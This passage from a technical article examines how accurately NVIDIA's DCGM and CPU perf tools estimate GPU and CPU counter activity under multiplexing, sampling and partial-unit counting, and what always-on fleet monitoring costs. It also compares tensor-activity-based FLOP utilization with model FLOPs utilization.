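These figures can be used to convert tensor activity to throughput. Dividing 253 by 0.93 gives 272 trillion operations per second at 100% tensor activity. If the same kernel ran half the time at the same clock speed, DCGM should report about 46.5%, or 126.5 trillion operations per second. Other kernels and number formats need their own calibration.

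An operator can also use the program to test whether a 30-second reading covers the whole 30 seconds. Graphics engine activity is the best metric for this because it doesn't depend on clock speed. In NVIDIA's example it was about 97% under load, so a 10-second load on an otherwise idle GPU should produce a reading of about 32%. If the load spans two intervals, the two readings should add up to about 32%. If DCGM measures only the last second of each interval, the reading will usually be 97% or zero, depending on whether the load was running then. Repeating the test at different times would help distinguish the two cases.

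For this test, the operator should run dcgmproftester with `--no-dcgm-validation`. Without that option, the program sets up its own DCGM watch to check the readings, which could shorten the interval at which the host engine collects them.

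## The error from counting only part of the time or part of the chip

When DCGM multiplexes metrics on Ampere and older GPUs, any reading for the whole interval is an estimate. Most published measurements of the error come from CPUs, which also have too few counters.

### Scaling up a partial count

On Linux, programmers usually read a CPU's counters with a tool called `perf`. If they request more events than the CPU can count at once, the operating system rotates the events through the counters, generally 100 or 1,000 times a second. The perf wiki's *Linux kernel profiling with perf* gives the formula for the final figure:

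estimated count = observed count × time enabled / time running.

A program can read time enabled and time running along with the count, according to the Linux man-pages' *perf_event_open(2)*. Time enabled is the total time for which the user requested the event, and time running is the part of it during which the event had a hardware counter. The coverage fraction, f, is time running divided by time enabled, so the formula divides the observed count by f. If a counter records 3 million cache misses while running for 2 of 6 seconds, `perf` reports 9 million.

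The estimate is very good for steady work. In one perf wiki example, a program runs an empty loop while `perf` counts clock cycles with three copies of the same event. The CPU has too few counters to run all three at once, so each copy runs only about 75% of the time. The three estimates differ by about 0.05%, and all are within about 0.1% of the count from a separate run without multiplexing.

Very short programs can finish before every event has been assigned a counter. In another example, a command uses 2.35 milliseconds of processor time, and four of the six hardware events never get a counter. `perf` marks these as "not counted", which distinguishes them from events with a real count of zero.

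NVIDIA publishes no formula or coverage fraction for DCGM, so it is not publicly known whether DCGM scales its readings in the same way. Many DCGM metrics are ratios, though, and these may not need explicit scaling. If DCGM counts both active and elapsed cycles only during a metric's own turns, dividing active cycles by elapsed cycles gives the average over those turns, which is the same estimate Linux would make. If it instead divides by the elapsed cycles of the whole interval, a metric with a coverage fraction of one third will read a third of its true value.

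An operator with a T4 could test whether DCGM compensates for the time when it isn't counting a metric by running dcgmproftester's constant tensor load twice. In the first run, the operator requests only tensor activity, and in the second, adds 64-bit and 16-bit floating-point activity, which belong to two conflicting groups, while keeping the reading rate low to avoid false zeros. If tensor activity reads 90% both times, DCGM compensates. If it drops to about 30% in the second run, DCGM probably doesn't.

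### Random error

Even with correct scaling, the estimate is wrong if the GPU behaves differently while the counter is off. We can calculate the likely error by dividing the interval into N equal slots, each as long as one turn. Activity across all the slots has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The counter is on for n of the slots, so f = n/N, and the tool reports the average activity in those n slots.

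Suppose first that the hardware picks the slots at random.

1. The average of n independent picks has a variance of σ²/n.
2. The hardware never observes the same slot twice, which reduces the variance by a factor of (N − n)/(N − 1). For large N this is close to 1 − f. If the hardware observes every slot, f is 1 and the error disappears.
3. The standard error is therefore σ√((1 − f)/n). Dividing by μ expresses it as a share of the true value.

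With CV, the coefficient of variation, equal to σ/μ, the result is

relative standard error = CV × √((1 − f)/n).

If a GPU's tensor activity is 100% in a fifth of the time slots and zero in the rest, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 2. If three groups of metrics share the time equally, the fraction of slots observed for each group, f, is 1/3. With 100 observed slots, the relative error is 2 × √((1 − 1/3)/100), or about 16%, and about 95% of readings would fall between 14% and 26%. With 10,000 observed slots, the relative error is about 1.6%, and about 95% of readings would fall between 19.4% and 20.6%.

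The error is much larger for rare bursts, as the following table shows for the same coverage fraction.

| Share of slots at full activity | CV | Relative error, 100 observed slots | Relative error, 10,000 observed slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 50% | 1 | 8.2% | 0.82% |
| 20% | 2 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 81% | 8.1% |

In the last row, the hardware observes 100 of 300 slots, and only three of the 300 are active. There is a 29% chance that the hardware misses all three and the tool reports zero.

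The number of observed slots depends on how long each turn lasts, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for DCGM. Linux's usual settings give turns of 1 or 10 milliseconds. The next table uses the GPU with 20% tensor activity and assumes each slot is either fully active or idle.

| Length of a turn | Error over 1 second | Error over 1 minute | Error over 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 8.9% | 1.2% | 0.15% |
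| 10 ms | 28% | 3.7% | 0.47% |
| 100 ms | 89% | 12% | 1.5% |

With 100-millisecond turns, a one-second reading would be almost worthless, but the average over an hour would be accurate enough for many purposes. Someone measuring how much computing a GPU did in a day can tolerate much more random error in each reading than someone looking for a brief stall.

Real schedulers usually rotate the events in a fixed order instead of picking slots at random, which works better for work that changes slowly. Suppose a GPU is busy for ten minutes and then idle for forty, and a counter runs for 100 of every 300 milliseconds. The counter runs for a third of the busy period, apart from a small error at the start and end, so the scaled estimate of busy time is wrong by at most 0.2 seconds in 600, or 0.03%.

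### Work that repeats in step with the counters

A fixed rotation causes much larger errors if the work repeats at the same rate. Suppose three counter groups take turns of 100 milliseconds each, and a program repeats a 300-millisecond step in which the tensor pipeline is active for the first 60 milliseconds. The true tensor activity is 20%. If the tensor counter's turn always covers those 60 milliseconds, the tool reports 60%, three times the true value. If the turn always comes later in the step, the tool reports zero. If the turn covers only part of the 60 milliseconds, the result is in between.

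This is called aliasing. Measuring for longer does not reduce the error, because every new step repeats it. The readings also agree closely with each other, so an analyst who judges their accuracy by their spread would think they are far more accurate than they are.

For activity in one unbroken stretch of each step, the possible range depends on how long the stretch is.

| True activity | Lowest possible estimate | Highest possible estimate |
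|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 40% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 100% |

When a GPU is nearly always busy, the estimate can be only slightly wrong. But it can be anywhere from zero to three times the true value if true activity is a third or less.

Not every regular step causes this problem. If the step lasts 100 milliseconds, each turn covers exactly one step and the estimate is correct. The estimate is also correct for a 200-millisecond step, because the counter covers the first half of one step and the second half of another. A 150-millisecond step causes aliasing because two steps fit exactly into one rotation, so the counter always misses the same 50 milliseconds of the step.

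If the step is slightly longer than the rotation, the estimate drifts. With a step of 301 milliseconds, the counter's turn moves 1 millisecond earlier in the step each time, so it takes about 90 seconds to pass through the whole step. An operator would see tensor activity rise from zero to 60% and fall back to zero every 90 seconds, although the job did not change. The average over many cycles would be right, but a 20-second average could be far off.

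Aliasing is likely when training a neural network, because training repeats one step thousands of times. In each step, the GPU calculates the model's output for a batch of data, works backward to find how to change the model, and updates it. Matrix multiplications dominate the first two stages. If many GPUs train the model together, they also exchange results, and the tensor pipeline may be idle for part of that exchange. Batches are usually the same size, so each step takes about the same time.

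Training on CPUs provides some evidence of this regularity. *PipeTune* (Rocha, Felber and colleagues, 2020) recorded 58 events while training a text classifier and found that some occurred equally often in each epoch, a full pass through the training data. An epoch contains many steps and lasted at least a few minutes in these jobs, so this shows that long stretches of training resemble each other, but not that individual steps repeat at exactly regular intervals.

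Rocha and colleagues had far more events than counters, so they used Linux's multiplexing and scaling. They took readings every second and stored the average for each epoch to limit the errors from periods when an event had no counter. Averaging works well against random error, but it would not remove aliasing if the steps stayed synchronized with the rotation of events through the counters.

Small variations in step time help break the pattern. If each 300-millisecond step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the variations add up to about 100 milliseconds after 400 steps, or two minutes. After 3,600 steps, or 18 minutes, they add up to about 300 milliseconds, which is a whole rotation. A measurement of several hours would cover most parts of the step fairly evenly, though it would be much less precise than the random-error formula implies.

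A scheduler could prevent accidental aliasing by randomizing the order or length of the turns. NVIDIA calls DCGM's multiplexing statistical sampling, which might mean that it randomizes them, but NVIDIA doesn't say so in the documentation. The operator can check for aliasing by requesting tensor activity alone for a few minutes during a steady part of the job and comparing the average with the multiplexed one.

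### Counts that contradict each other

Multiplexing also causes errors when counters are compared, because different groups of counters run during different parts of the work. *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (Becker and Chakraborty, 2018) gives the example of a CPU that appears to have more L2 cache misses than L3 cache accesses. This should be impossible on that CPU, because a request that misses the L2 cache goes on to the L3. It can happen if the L2 counter runs during a phase with many misses and the L3 counter runs during one with fewer.

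Programmers can reduce the problem by grouping related events so that the GPU always counts them at the same time. The estimates for the group may still be too high or too low, but they share the same error. If the counters happen to run during a busy phase, the estimates of hits and lookups will both be too high, but the hit rate will be correct for that phase.

The T4's metric groups have the same benefit. Tensor activity and SM activity are in one group, so they should cover the same periods even when DCGM alternates between groups. Dividing tensor activity by SM activity would give a sensible figure for how heavily the active SMs used their tensor pipelines. On a V100, DCGM collects the two metrics at different times, so the ratio could be wrong even if each long-term average were nearly right.

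CPUs cannot count some events at the same time, and if a programmer puts those events in the same group, Linux may not count them at all. For programs that cannot be run again, Becker and Chakraborty recommend weak groups, a newer option that Linux can split up if necessary. For repeatable programs, they recommend grouping the events and running the program several times without multiplexing.

Other researchers choose few enough events to count them all at the same time. *SAHM* (2025), which examines how programs behave on a recent Intel CPU, uses only seven counter values because the CPU can track seven at once. Readings taken every 100 milliseconds agreed almost perfectly with the totals for the whole run.

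### How large the errors are on CPUs

In *BayesPerf*, Banerjee and Kalbarczyk (2021) measured the error from multiplexing on two servers, one with Intel Xeon E5-2695 processors and the other with IBM Power9 processors. The servers also contained NVIDIA GPUs, but the error figures cover only the CPUs' counters. They ran 29 workloads from HiBench, a benchmark suite that includes machine learning, database queries, web search and live data processing. On each type of processor, they measured ten metrics, each calculated from several raw counters. Such metrics quickly use up the available hardware counters. One Intel metric, which measures how often the later stages of the processor hold up its work, needs 16 counters.

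Programs behave slightly differently every time they run, so Banerjee and Kalbarczyk had no exact count to compare the results with. They ran each workload once with multiplexing and once without it, aligned the two series of readings with an algorithm that stretches or compresses parts of the timeline, and measured the remaining difference. They also adjusted for the difference between two runs without multiplexing, so that ordinary variation between runs would not count as multiplexing error.

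| Method | Average error, Intel Xeon | Average error, IBM Power9 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux scaling | 39.25% | 40.1% |
| CounterMiner | 29.28% | 28.31% |
| BayesPerf | 8.06% | 7.6% |

Errors grew with the number of events. In a separate test on an Intel processor, multiplexing 35 events gave an average error of 58% relative to runs that measured four events at a time. With 29 events, enough for three of Intel's standard metrics, the error was about 45%. If the processor could count only four events at once, each of the 35 had a coverage fraction of about 11%.

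These figures describe errors in a time series, not in a total. Suppose a program causes exactly 100 cache misses every second, and the estimates alternate between 60 and 140. Each reading is wrong by 40%, but the total over a minute is correct. A scheduler that reacts to every reading would make poor decisions with this data, while a monthly report on computing use might be unaffected. The 40% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for a long-term total. Aliasing could still make the total wrong, but Banerjee and Kalbarczyk did not measure that separately.

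Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPoint*, found a similar increase in noise on Intel's Haswell processors while testing assumptions about how the processor translates memory addresses. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, and when a translation isn't there, the processor looks it up in a table in memory. If every miss leads to its own lookup, completed instructions can't have more misses than there are completed lookups. Lindsay and colleagues checked this rule while multiplexing more and more events. Once 19 events were active, the noise was too large to tell with 99% confidence whether the processor had broken the rule.

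### Correcting the estimates

BayesPerf reduces the error by using known relationships between events. For instance, on a simple processor, memory traffic is the sum of the data that the CPU fetches after cache misses and the data that other devices transfer directly. Suppose the first turn counts cache misses and memory traffic, and the second counts memory traffic and device transfers. If memory traffic doubles in the second turn while device transfers stay low, cache misses must have risen too. Linux's scaling would not detect this rise because no counter was recording cache misses during that turn.

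This requires successive turns to have something in common, so BayesPerf replaces Linux's simple rotation with a schedule in which neighboring turns share an event, or at least contain events with a known relationship. It then combines the readings with these known relationships to calculate a probability distribution for every event, including those without a counter at that moment. The user gets each event's most likely value and a measure of its uncertainty.

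BayesPerf's calculation made reading a counter take about nine times as long as usual when it ran in software, so Banerjee and Kalbarczyk built an accelerator from a programmable chip, which reduced the extra time to less than 2%. The method also assumes that measurement errors are random and average zero. A shared event might still reveal some aliasing, depending on how closely it is related to the other events, because it is counted during turns when they are not.

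CounterMiner, a method from 2018, removes values that don't fit the rest of the data. It normally works on a complete recording after the program has finished. Banerjee and Kalbarczyk used it on live data, for which it wasn't designed, so it might do better than the table suggests when used as intended. With bursty work, it also risks removing real bursts, since they can look like errors.

Lindsay and colleagues use the correlations between events to narrow the range of plausible combinations of counts, without trying to recover the correct count. For example, misses in the translation cache and lookups in memory tend to rise together, so if the estimate for one is 10% too high, the estimate for the other is often about 10% too high as well. The difference between them is therefore much more certain than either count, and that difference shows whether the processor broke the rule.

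### Whether the CPU results apply to GPUs

No published work appears to measure multiplexing error on a GPU. The closest comparison is by Wassermann and colleagues, who checked GPM readings on H100s against Nsight Compute. GPM collects all its metrics together on these GPUs, so the differences they found came from other causes.

The CPU percentages are a poor guide to DCGM on a T4 or an A100. DCGM has fewer groups to rotate. A T4 has at most three conflicting groups, so each metric could have a coverage fraction of about a third, whereas a CPU event may have a tenth or less. But DCGM's turns may be much longer than the 1 to 10 milliseconds usual on Linux, which would leave fewer observed slots in each reading.

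A web search program on a CPU switches between many kinds of task, while a GPU training a model repeats a few kinds of kernel in a regular order. A GPU might therefore have less random error than the CPUs in these studies, but more risk of aliasing.

The correction methods would also need new information to work on an NVIDIA GPU. BayesPerf takes the relationships between counters from the processor manufacturers' manuals. Someone would have to work out similar relationships for the GPU and get readings from each turn, and DCGM's documentation doesn't describe a way to get those readings.

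An operator could test this directly by running the same training job twice on a T4, first collecting tensor activity alone and then collecting it with conflicting metrics, and comparing the individual readings and the total. Changing the batch size would change the step time and show whether aliasing made a difference.

### Counting on some of the units

The same problem occurs if a tool counts events on only some of the GPU's identical units, as NVIDIA's older profiler could. It had two kinds of hardware counter. One could count events on all the SMs at once, but not on other units. The other could count events anywhere on the chip, but for many types of unit it could observe only some of the copies in each pass.

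If a counter covered only some of the units, the profiler scaled up the result:

estimated total = observed count × number of units / number of observed units.

NVIDIA warned that this assumes the work is spread evenly over the units. The profiler also reported the minimum, maximum and standard deviation over the observed units, so the user could see whether at least those units had similar loads.

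Wang and colleagues profiled an attention kernel whose 128 pieces of work were spread unevenly over 78 SMs. A tool that counted the pieces on only 26 of those SMs and multiplied by three could have misestimated the total because of that uneven spread.

| SMs observed | Pieces observed | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 with two pieces each | 52 | 156 | 22% too high |
| 26 with one piece each | 26 | 78 | 39% too low |

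In both cases the observed SMs have identical loads, so their standard deviation is zero and can't be used to detect the error. If the tool picked the 26 SMs at random, the random-error formula would apply, with SMs in place of time slots. The CV here is about 0.29, which would give a relative error of about 5%. But the hardware determines which units a counter can observe, and the selection may not be random.

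L2 cache traffic can be even more uneven. In Wang and colleagues' H100 test, half of the cache slices received about four times as many requests as the other half. Doubling the count from the busier half would overestimate total traffic by about 60%, and doubling the count from the quieter half would underestimate it by the same amount.

The error is largest for small kernels. If a kernel uses a single SM and the tool counts events on half of the GPU's SMs, the estimate is either zero or twice the true count. Running the kernel longer doesn't reduce this error if it stays on the same SM.

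The profiler could avoid scaling by repeating the kernel until it had observed every unit, then adding up the results. This works only if the GPU distributes the work the same way each time. Suppose the profiler observes half of the SMs in the first pass and the other half in the second. It counts work twice if that work runs on an observed SM in both passes, and misses it if the work runs on an unobserved SM in both. These errors can occur even though the profiler has observed every SM. NVIDIA therefore recommended that users who had to combine counters from different passes use only those that covered every unit within a single pass.

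DCGM's SM activity metric should not have this problem, because NVIDIA defines it as an average over all the SMs. A tool that covers only some units and also multiplexes its counters misses events for both reasons. If it observes half the units for a third of the time, it observes only a sixth of the GPU's activity and has to multiply its counts by six to estimate the total.

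## Overhead and accuracy of always-on collection in data centers

Even without replay or multiplexing, always-on collection can slow down work on the GPU, take CPU time on the server, and use network bandwidth and disk space. It can also block profilers that need the same counters. NVIDIA says DCGM has a low performance overhead but gives no figure, and few published measurements test this claim.

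### Slowdown of GPU work

Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Robroek and Tözün (2023) ran the most direct test in *Profiling & Monitoring Deep Learning Training Tasks*. On a workstation with A100s, they trained a small network for classifying handwritten digits and ResNet50, a much larger standard image classifier. They trained each without monitoring and with one tool at a time. The table gives the average time for one pass through the training data.

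| Tool | Small network | Change | ResNet50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 s | – | 37.06 min | – |
| `nvidia-smi` | 9.61 s | 0% | 37.04 min | −0.1% |
| DCGM | 9.68 s | +0.7% | 37.19 min | +0.4% |
| Nsight Systems | 9.88 s | +2.8% | 39.13 min | +5.6% |
| PyTorch Profiler | 13.65 s | +42% | – | – |

Some of DCGM's apparent slowdown may be noise. The Linux command `top`, which shows processor use and doesn't read the GPU's counters, also appeared to add 0.5% to the small network's time and 0.1% to ResNet50's. The results suggest that DCGM's slowdown is below 1% on an A100. The DCGM metrics included SM activity, SM occupancy and memory activity, but the study doesn't report how often they were read, so it doesn't show whether the slowdown grows at 100-millisecond intervals.

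*Moneo*, Microsoft Azure's monitoring system for GPU clusters, doesn't collect tensor or floating-point activity by default. Its developers warn that the profiling counters add overhead that may affect the workload. Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for managing GPU workloads, also leaves DCGM's profiling metrics off by default, but NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* gives no reason for this.

Small slowdowns are hard to measure. If a job's running time varies by 0.5% from run to run, an operator needs about 200 runs with DCGM and 200 without it to estimate the slowdown with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. A slowdown of 0.1% would be only twice that standard error, but on a fleet of 10,000 GPUs it is equivalent to losing ten GPUs.

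Recording the start and end of every kernel generally adds more overhead than reading a few counters. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that adds less than 2% to training time. In the same tests, PyTorch Profiler made each training step 20–44% longer and eventually ran out of memory. Training couldn't finish when Nsight Systems was left on throughout.

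### Processor time and access to the counters

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) measured the processor time needed to take readings every 100 milliseconds, DCGM's shortest documented interval. In fall 2024, they monitored 319 A100s on 89 servers at a university. On a server with four GPUs, each round of readings took about 0.8 milliseconds. Once a minute, their program spent another 60 milliseconds writing about 24,000 rows to a local database.

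The readings therefore used 0.8% of one CPU core and the writing used 0.1%. Each server had 48 cores, so the total was about 0.02% of its CPU capacity. This figure may leave out background work by DCGM's host engine, if that ran as a separate process. Sheinberg and colleagues also call the overhead on the GPUs negligible, but give no figure for it.

When DCGM shares the counters with other tools, the operator loses data instead of processor time. If an engineer pauses DCGM for ten minutes to use Nsight Compute on an eight-GPU server, the operator loses 80 GPU-minutes of profiling metrics, or 0.7% of that server's record for the day.

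### Storing and sending the readings

Suppose an operator stores 12 fields from each of 10,000 GPUs, with one 8-byte value a second for each field. The values take up

10,000 × 12 × 8 × 86,400 = 82.9 billion bytes,

or about 83 GB a day, before compression and without timestamps. An 8-byte timestamp for every value would double this. If the 12 fields share one timestamp, it adds only a twelfth.

| Interval | Data per day | Data per year |
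|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 829 GB | 303 TB |
| 1 s | 83 GB | 30 TB |
| 30 s | 2.8 GB | 1 TB |

The storage format can affect data volume as much as the number of fields. Sheinberg and colleagues' database grew by about 1.5 GB a day on each server, or roughly 42 bytes per row, about five times the size of an 8-byte value. Compression reduces the volume. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that one-second readings from an academic cluster, including host and job data, took up 20–100 MB per server per day after compression. An eight-GPU server in the example would produce 66 MB a day before compression.

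Sending the example's raw values would require less than 1 MB/s for the whole fleet. DCGM Exporter publishes text, which takes more space. If each value took 200 bytes (an invented figure), the traffic would be 24 MB/s, which is still small spread over more than a thousand servers.

A 30-second interval cuts the data volume thirtyfold but blurs short events. If a GPU with steady 90% tensor activity stalls for one second, a reading that covers exactly that second falls to zero, while the 30-second average falls only to 87%. Sheinberg and colleagues found regular bursts of communication between GPUs in the multi-GPU jobs they examined. A 30-second average would flatten any pattern that repeats every few seconds.

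The operator could also collect readings every second and store only the average, minimum and maximum for each 30-second interval. This would use 8.3 GB of storage a day in the example. It would preserve evidence of the stall but not the second in which it happened.

### Converting tensor activity to utilization

Tensor activity counts busy cycles, so it doesn't directly measure how much arithmetic a GPU has done. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversion that NVIDIA uses on its own clusters and compares it with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the usual measure of training efficiency. MFU is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications, that a model's structure requires, divided by the number the GPUs could have performed in the same time at peak speed.

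Each training program has to calculate its own MFU, and only about 20% of the workloads on the clusters did so. Pedersen and colleagues instead calculate what they call overall FLOP utilization (OFU) from two DCGM readings:

OFU = tensor activity × current clock speed / maximum clock speed.

Tensor activity approximates the share of possible operations that the GPU performs in each cycle. A slower clock means fewer cycles per second, so the OFU formula multiplies tensor activity by the ratio of the actual clock to the maximum clock. For example, an H100's tensor cores have a maximum clock of 1,830 MHz. At 60% tensor activity and 1,525 MHz, its OFU is 60% × 1,525/1,830, or 50%.

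Converting OFU to operations per second requires the GPU's peak speed. An H100 has 132 SMs, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit tensor operations per cycle. At 1,830 MHz, its peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so 50% OFU is about 495 trillion. The H100's general SM clock can reach 1,980 MHz. An operator who used that as the maximum would calculate an OFU of 46% instead of 50%, and collecting more samples would not correct the error.

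### Errors from sampling

DCGM averages tensor activity over the interval but reads the clock at a single instant. When an H100 repeated one large matrix multiplication, clock readings taken 1,000 times a second ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz, with a mean of 1,352 MHz and a standard deviation of 32 MHz, or 2.4% of the mean. If the true OFU is 55%, a 2.4% clock error shifts a single result by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging 100 independent readings would reduce the typical error to 0.13 points.

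Pedersen and colleagues tested how the sampling interval affects the accuracy of OFU on a GB200. They multiplied matrices for 50 minutes, took readings every second, and then calculated OFU from only some of the readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, the 95% error range was at most ±0.22 percentage points, for an OFU of about 55%. With one every 5 seconds, it was at most ±0.07 points. They compared these results with the one-second readings, so the test would not reveal an error that affected both.

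The matrix multiplications kept the GPU busy throughout, but clock samples can cause much larger errors when a GPU alternates between work and idling. Suppose an H100 uses its tensor cores fully at 1,830 MHz for 0.2 seconds of every second, then idles at 345 MHz. Tensor activity is 57% rather than 20% because the GPU runs fewer cycles per second while idle. The correct OFU is 20%, but a clock sample from the idle period gives 11%, and one from the busy period gives 57%. The average approaches 20% if the samples are taken at random times, but not if they are synchronized with the work.

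According to Pedersen and colleagues, DCGM averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds, and they recommend collecting it at least every 30 seconds. Collecting one reading a minute could therefore leave half of each minute unmeasured.

### Errors from what the counter means

Some counters measure something slightly different from what the operator wants to know, and reading them more often doesn't help. For example, GPUs multiply matrices in rectangular blocks called tiles. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles, the software fills the remaining space with zeros, which the tensor cores also process.

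Tiles of 128 by 256 cover a 4,096 by 4,096 result matrix exactly. A 4,100 by 4,100 matrix needs 33 rows of 17 tiles, which cover 4,224 by 4,352 elements, or 9.4% more than the matrix contains. Tensor activity includes this extra work, but MFU does not. For matrices of at least 4,096 by 4,096, Pedersen and colleagues measured average overheads of 2–3% when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% when they were not. Below 512 by 512, the overhead could exceed 50%.

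They then tested OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, 500 for each combination of GPU and number format. Each ran for five minutes, so the true number of useful operations per second was known. They also used Nsight Compute to count the operations the hardware performed, and corrected OFU for the padding.

| GPU | Number format | Average error, OFU | Average error after correction |
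|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 (16-bit) | 1.90 points | 0.06 points |
| H100 | TF32 (19-bit) | 3.46 points | 0.50 points |
| H100 | FP8 (8-bit) | 1.58 points | 0.07 points |
| GB200 | FP16 | 1.08 points | 1.04 points |
| GB200 | TF32 | 2.10 points | 1.03 points |
| GB200 | FP8 | 0.64 points | 0.70 points |
| GB200 | NVFP4 (4-bit) | 1.21 points | 1.15 points |

On the H100, the correction removed almost all the error, so padding caused most of it. On the GB200, an underestimate of about 1 point remained, which Pedersen and colleagues tentatively attribute to sampling overhead. They took these readings with Nsight Systems at 10,000 samples a second, so the table shows how well the formula works under good conditions. It doesn't show how accurate DCGM is with a reading every 30 seconds. An operator also can't apply the correction to an ordinary training job without profiling its kernels.

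The number format changes what a given OFU means. An H100 at 50% OFU performs about 495 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 989 trillion in FP8. If a job uses several formats, the right peak depends on how much work it does in each:

effective peak = total operations / sum of (operations in each format / peak for that format).

A GB200 has a peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 5,000 trillion in FP8. If it does half its operations in each format, its effective peak is 3,333 trillion per second. A plain average, 3,750 trillion, is too high because the GPU spends two thirds of its time on the slower format.

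OFU also excludes arithmetic outside the tensor cores. This hardly matters for language models, since matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer. But a scientific simulation that uses only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would have an OFU of zero, even if it kept the GPU busy.

Wassermann and colleagues found a much larger difference when they compared GPM with Nsight Compute on H100s, using a chemistry program, the supercomputer benchmark HPL and the SPEChpc 2021 benchmark suite. The raw GPM readings differed from Nsight Compute's by an average of 28.35 percentage points for SM activity and 8.74 points for SM occupancy. This is a difference of definition, because Nsight Compute measures only the time when kernels are running, while GPM also includes the time between kernels, when the clock may be slower.

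They converted the GPM readings with

activity during kernels = (average clock × raw reading) / (clock during kernels × share of time with a kernel running).

In one example, the raw reading was 30%, the average clock was 1,634.5 MHz, and kernels ran for 60% of the time at 1,850 MHz, which gives a converted value of 44%. Across all the test programs, the conversion reduced the average differences to 2.31 and 0.95 points without additional readings from the GPU's counters. Most of the original gap therefore came from what each tool averaged over.

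### Agreement on production jobs

Pedersen and colleagues also compared OFU with MFU on 608 real training jobs, which ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. This time, DCGM supplied the readings every 30 seconds. The averages were almost equal, at 25.0% for OFU and 25.1% for MFU, but the two figures for a job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53.

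Some of the disagreement between MFU and OFU came from errors in calculating MFU. One job on 288 GPUs had an MFU of 54.27% and an OFU of 25.58%. Its training software calculated MFU as if parts of the model worked on lists of 2,048 numbers, although the model had first compressed them to 512. The corrected MFU was 18.45%. The team found a second counting error in models that combine several types of layer.

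Without the 82 jobs affected by these errors, the correlation rises to 0.78, the figure in the study's abstract. That figure probably overstates the agreement in ordinary use. The team found the counting errors by looking at the jobs with the largest disagreements, so they were less likely to notice smaller errors. OFU and MFU still differed by more than 10 points in 16.7% of the remaining jobs. For the 288-GPU job, OFU was still 7 points higher than the corrected MFU.

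The size of the disagreement varied widely between groups of jobs:

| GPUs per job | Number of jobs | Average MFU | Average difference from OFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 points |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 points |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 points |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 points |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 points |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 points |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 points |

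The average difference was below 5 points in every group with at least 736 GPUs. The study explains the result for 288 GPUs but not the one for 16 GPUs, where the difference was about half the MFU. The differences within the 16-GPU group varied little, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Random sampling noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the differences probably had a common cause, either in how the jobs calculated MFU or in how OFU measured the jobs.

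OFU tracked MFU more closely on a long training run with 6,144 GB200s. Over 711 hours, the correlation was 0.718 for individual readings and 0.977 for the averages of 174 jobs. Averaging removed much of the noise from clock samples and brief changes in the workload. All of these jobs belonged to one training run, though, so they were much more alike than the 608 jobs on H100s.

MFU and OFU can differ even when both are correct, because they can count different work. A model trained on 256 GB200s had an MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. To save memory, the program discarded intermediate results and recalculated them later, but the MFU formula didn't count the recalculation. Including it raised MFU to 33%. The repeated work belongs in a measure of how much computing the GPUs did, but not necessarily in a measure of training progress.

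A low OFU also doesn't identify its cause. On a robotics job with 256 H100s, engineers noticed a problem because OFU was low, but they needed PyTorch Profiler to find that a debugging option had left the tensor cores waiting for extra checks between GPUs. Turning the option off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5.

### Showing the readings to users

Monitoring can also help users find such problems in their own jobs. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with 10,752 GH200s. Its users complained that the speed of their programs varied while the standard GPU utilization figure stayed constant. That figure measures how often a GPU is in use, not how much of it is busy. In Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues' tests on an A100, even a kernel with a single thread could produce about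 90% graphics engine activity.

The team at Alps built a tool that calculates a simple saturation score from DCGM's metrics. DCGM has no information about which GPUs the cluster's scheduler has assigned to a job, so the tool starts alongside each of the job's processes, identifies its GPUs, and has the local DCGM service monitor them as a group. It then combines the results from all the servers. Users can also plot SM activity, tensor activity, memory use and NVLink traffic over time. Schuppli and colleagues call DCGM's overhead minimal but, like Pedersen and colleagues, don't measure it.

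A separate monitoring system at Alps collects GPU temperatures, memory errors and network counters. The team is designing job dashboards that also accept measurements from the user's program, such as the time per training step. A user could then check whether a slow step coincided with an overheated GPU or a network problem.

### Penrose: a small sample from many GPUs

DCGM collects a short list of metrics from every GPU it monitors. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proposes collecting many more counters by taking very few samples from each machine. The goal is to show chip designers how people use GPUs in practice, including for private programs that the designers can't run themselves.

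Penrose measures one kernel in every 10,000 and uses only metrics that don't need replay. It works as follows:

1. The user's computer picks a random starting point in the sequence of kernels and measures every 10,000th kernel from there. It picks a new starting point every ten minutes.
2. It identifies the program by a fingerprint of its kernel sequence, without revealing the program's name.
3. It sorts the measurements into a histogram with 128 bins, which shows how often the counter had a low, medium or high value.
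4. After 10,000 measurements, it encrypts the histogram and sends it through the anonymity network Tor.
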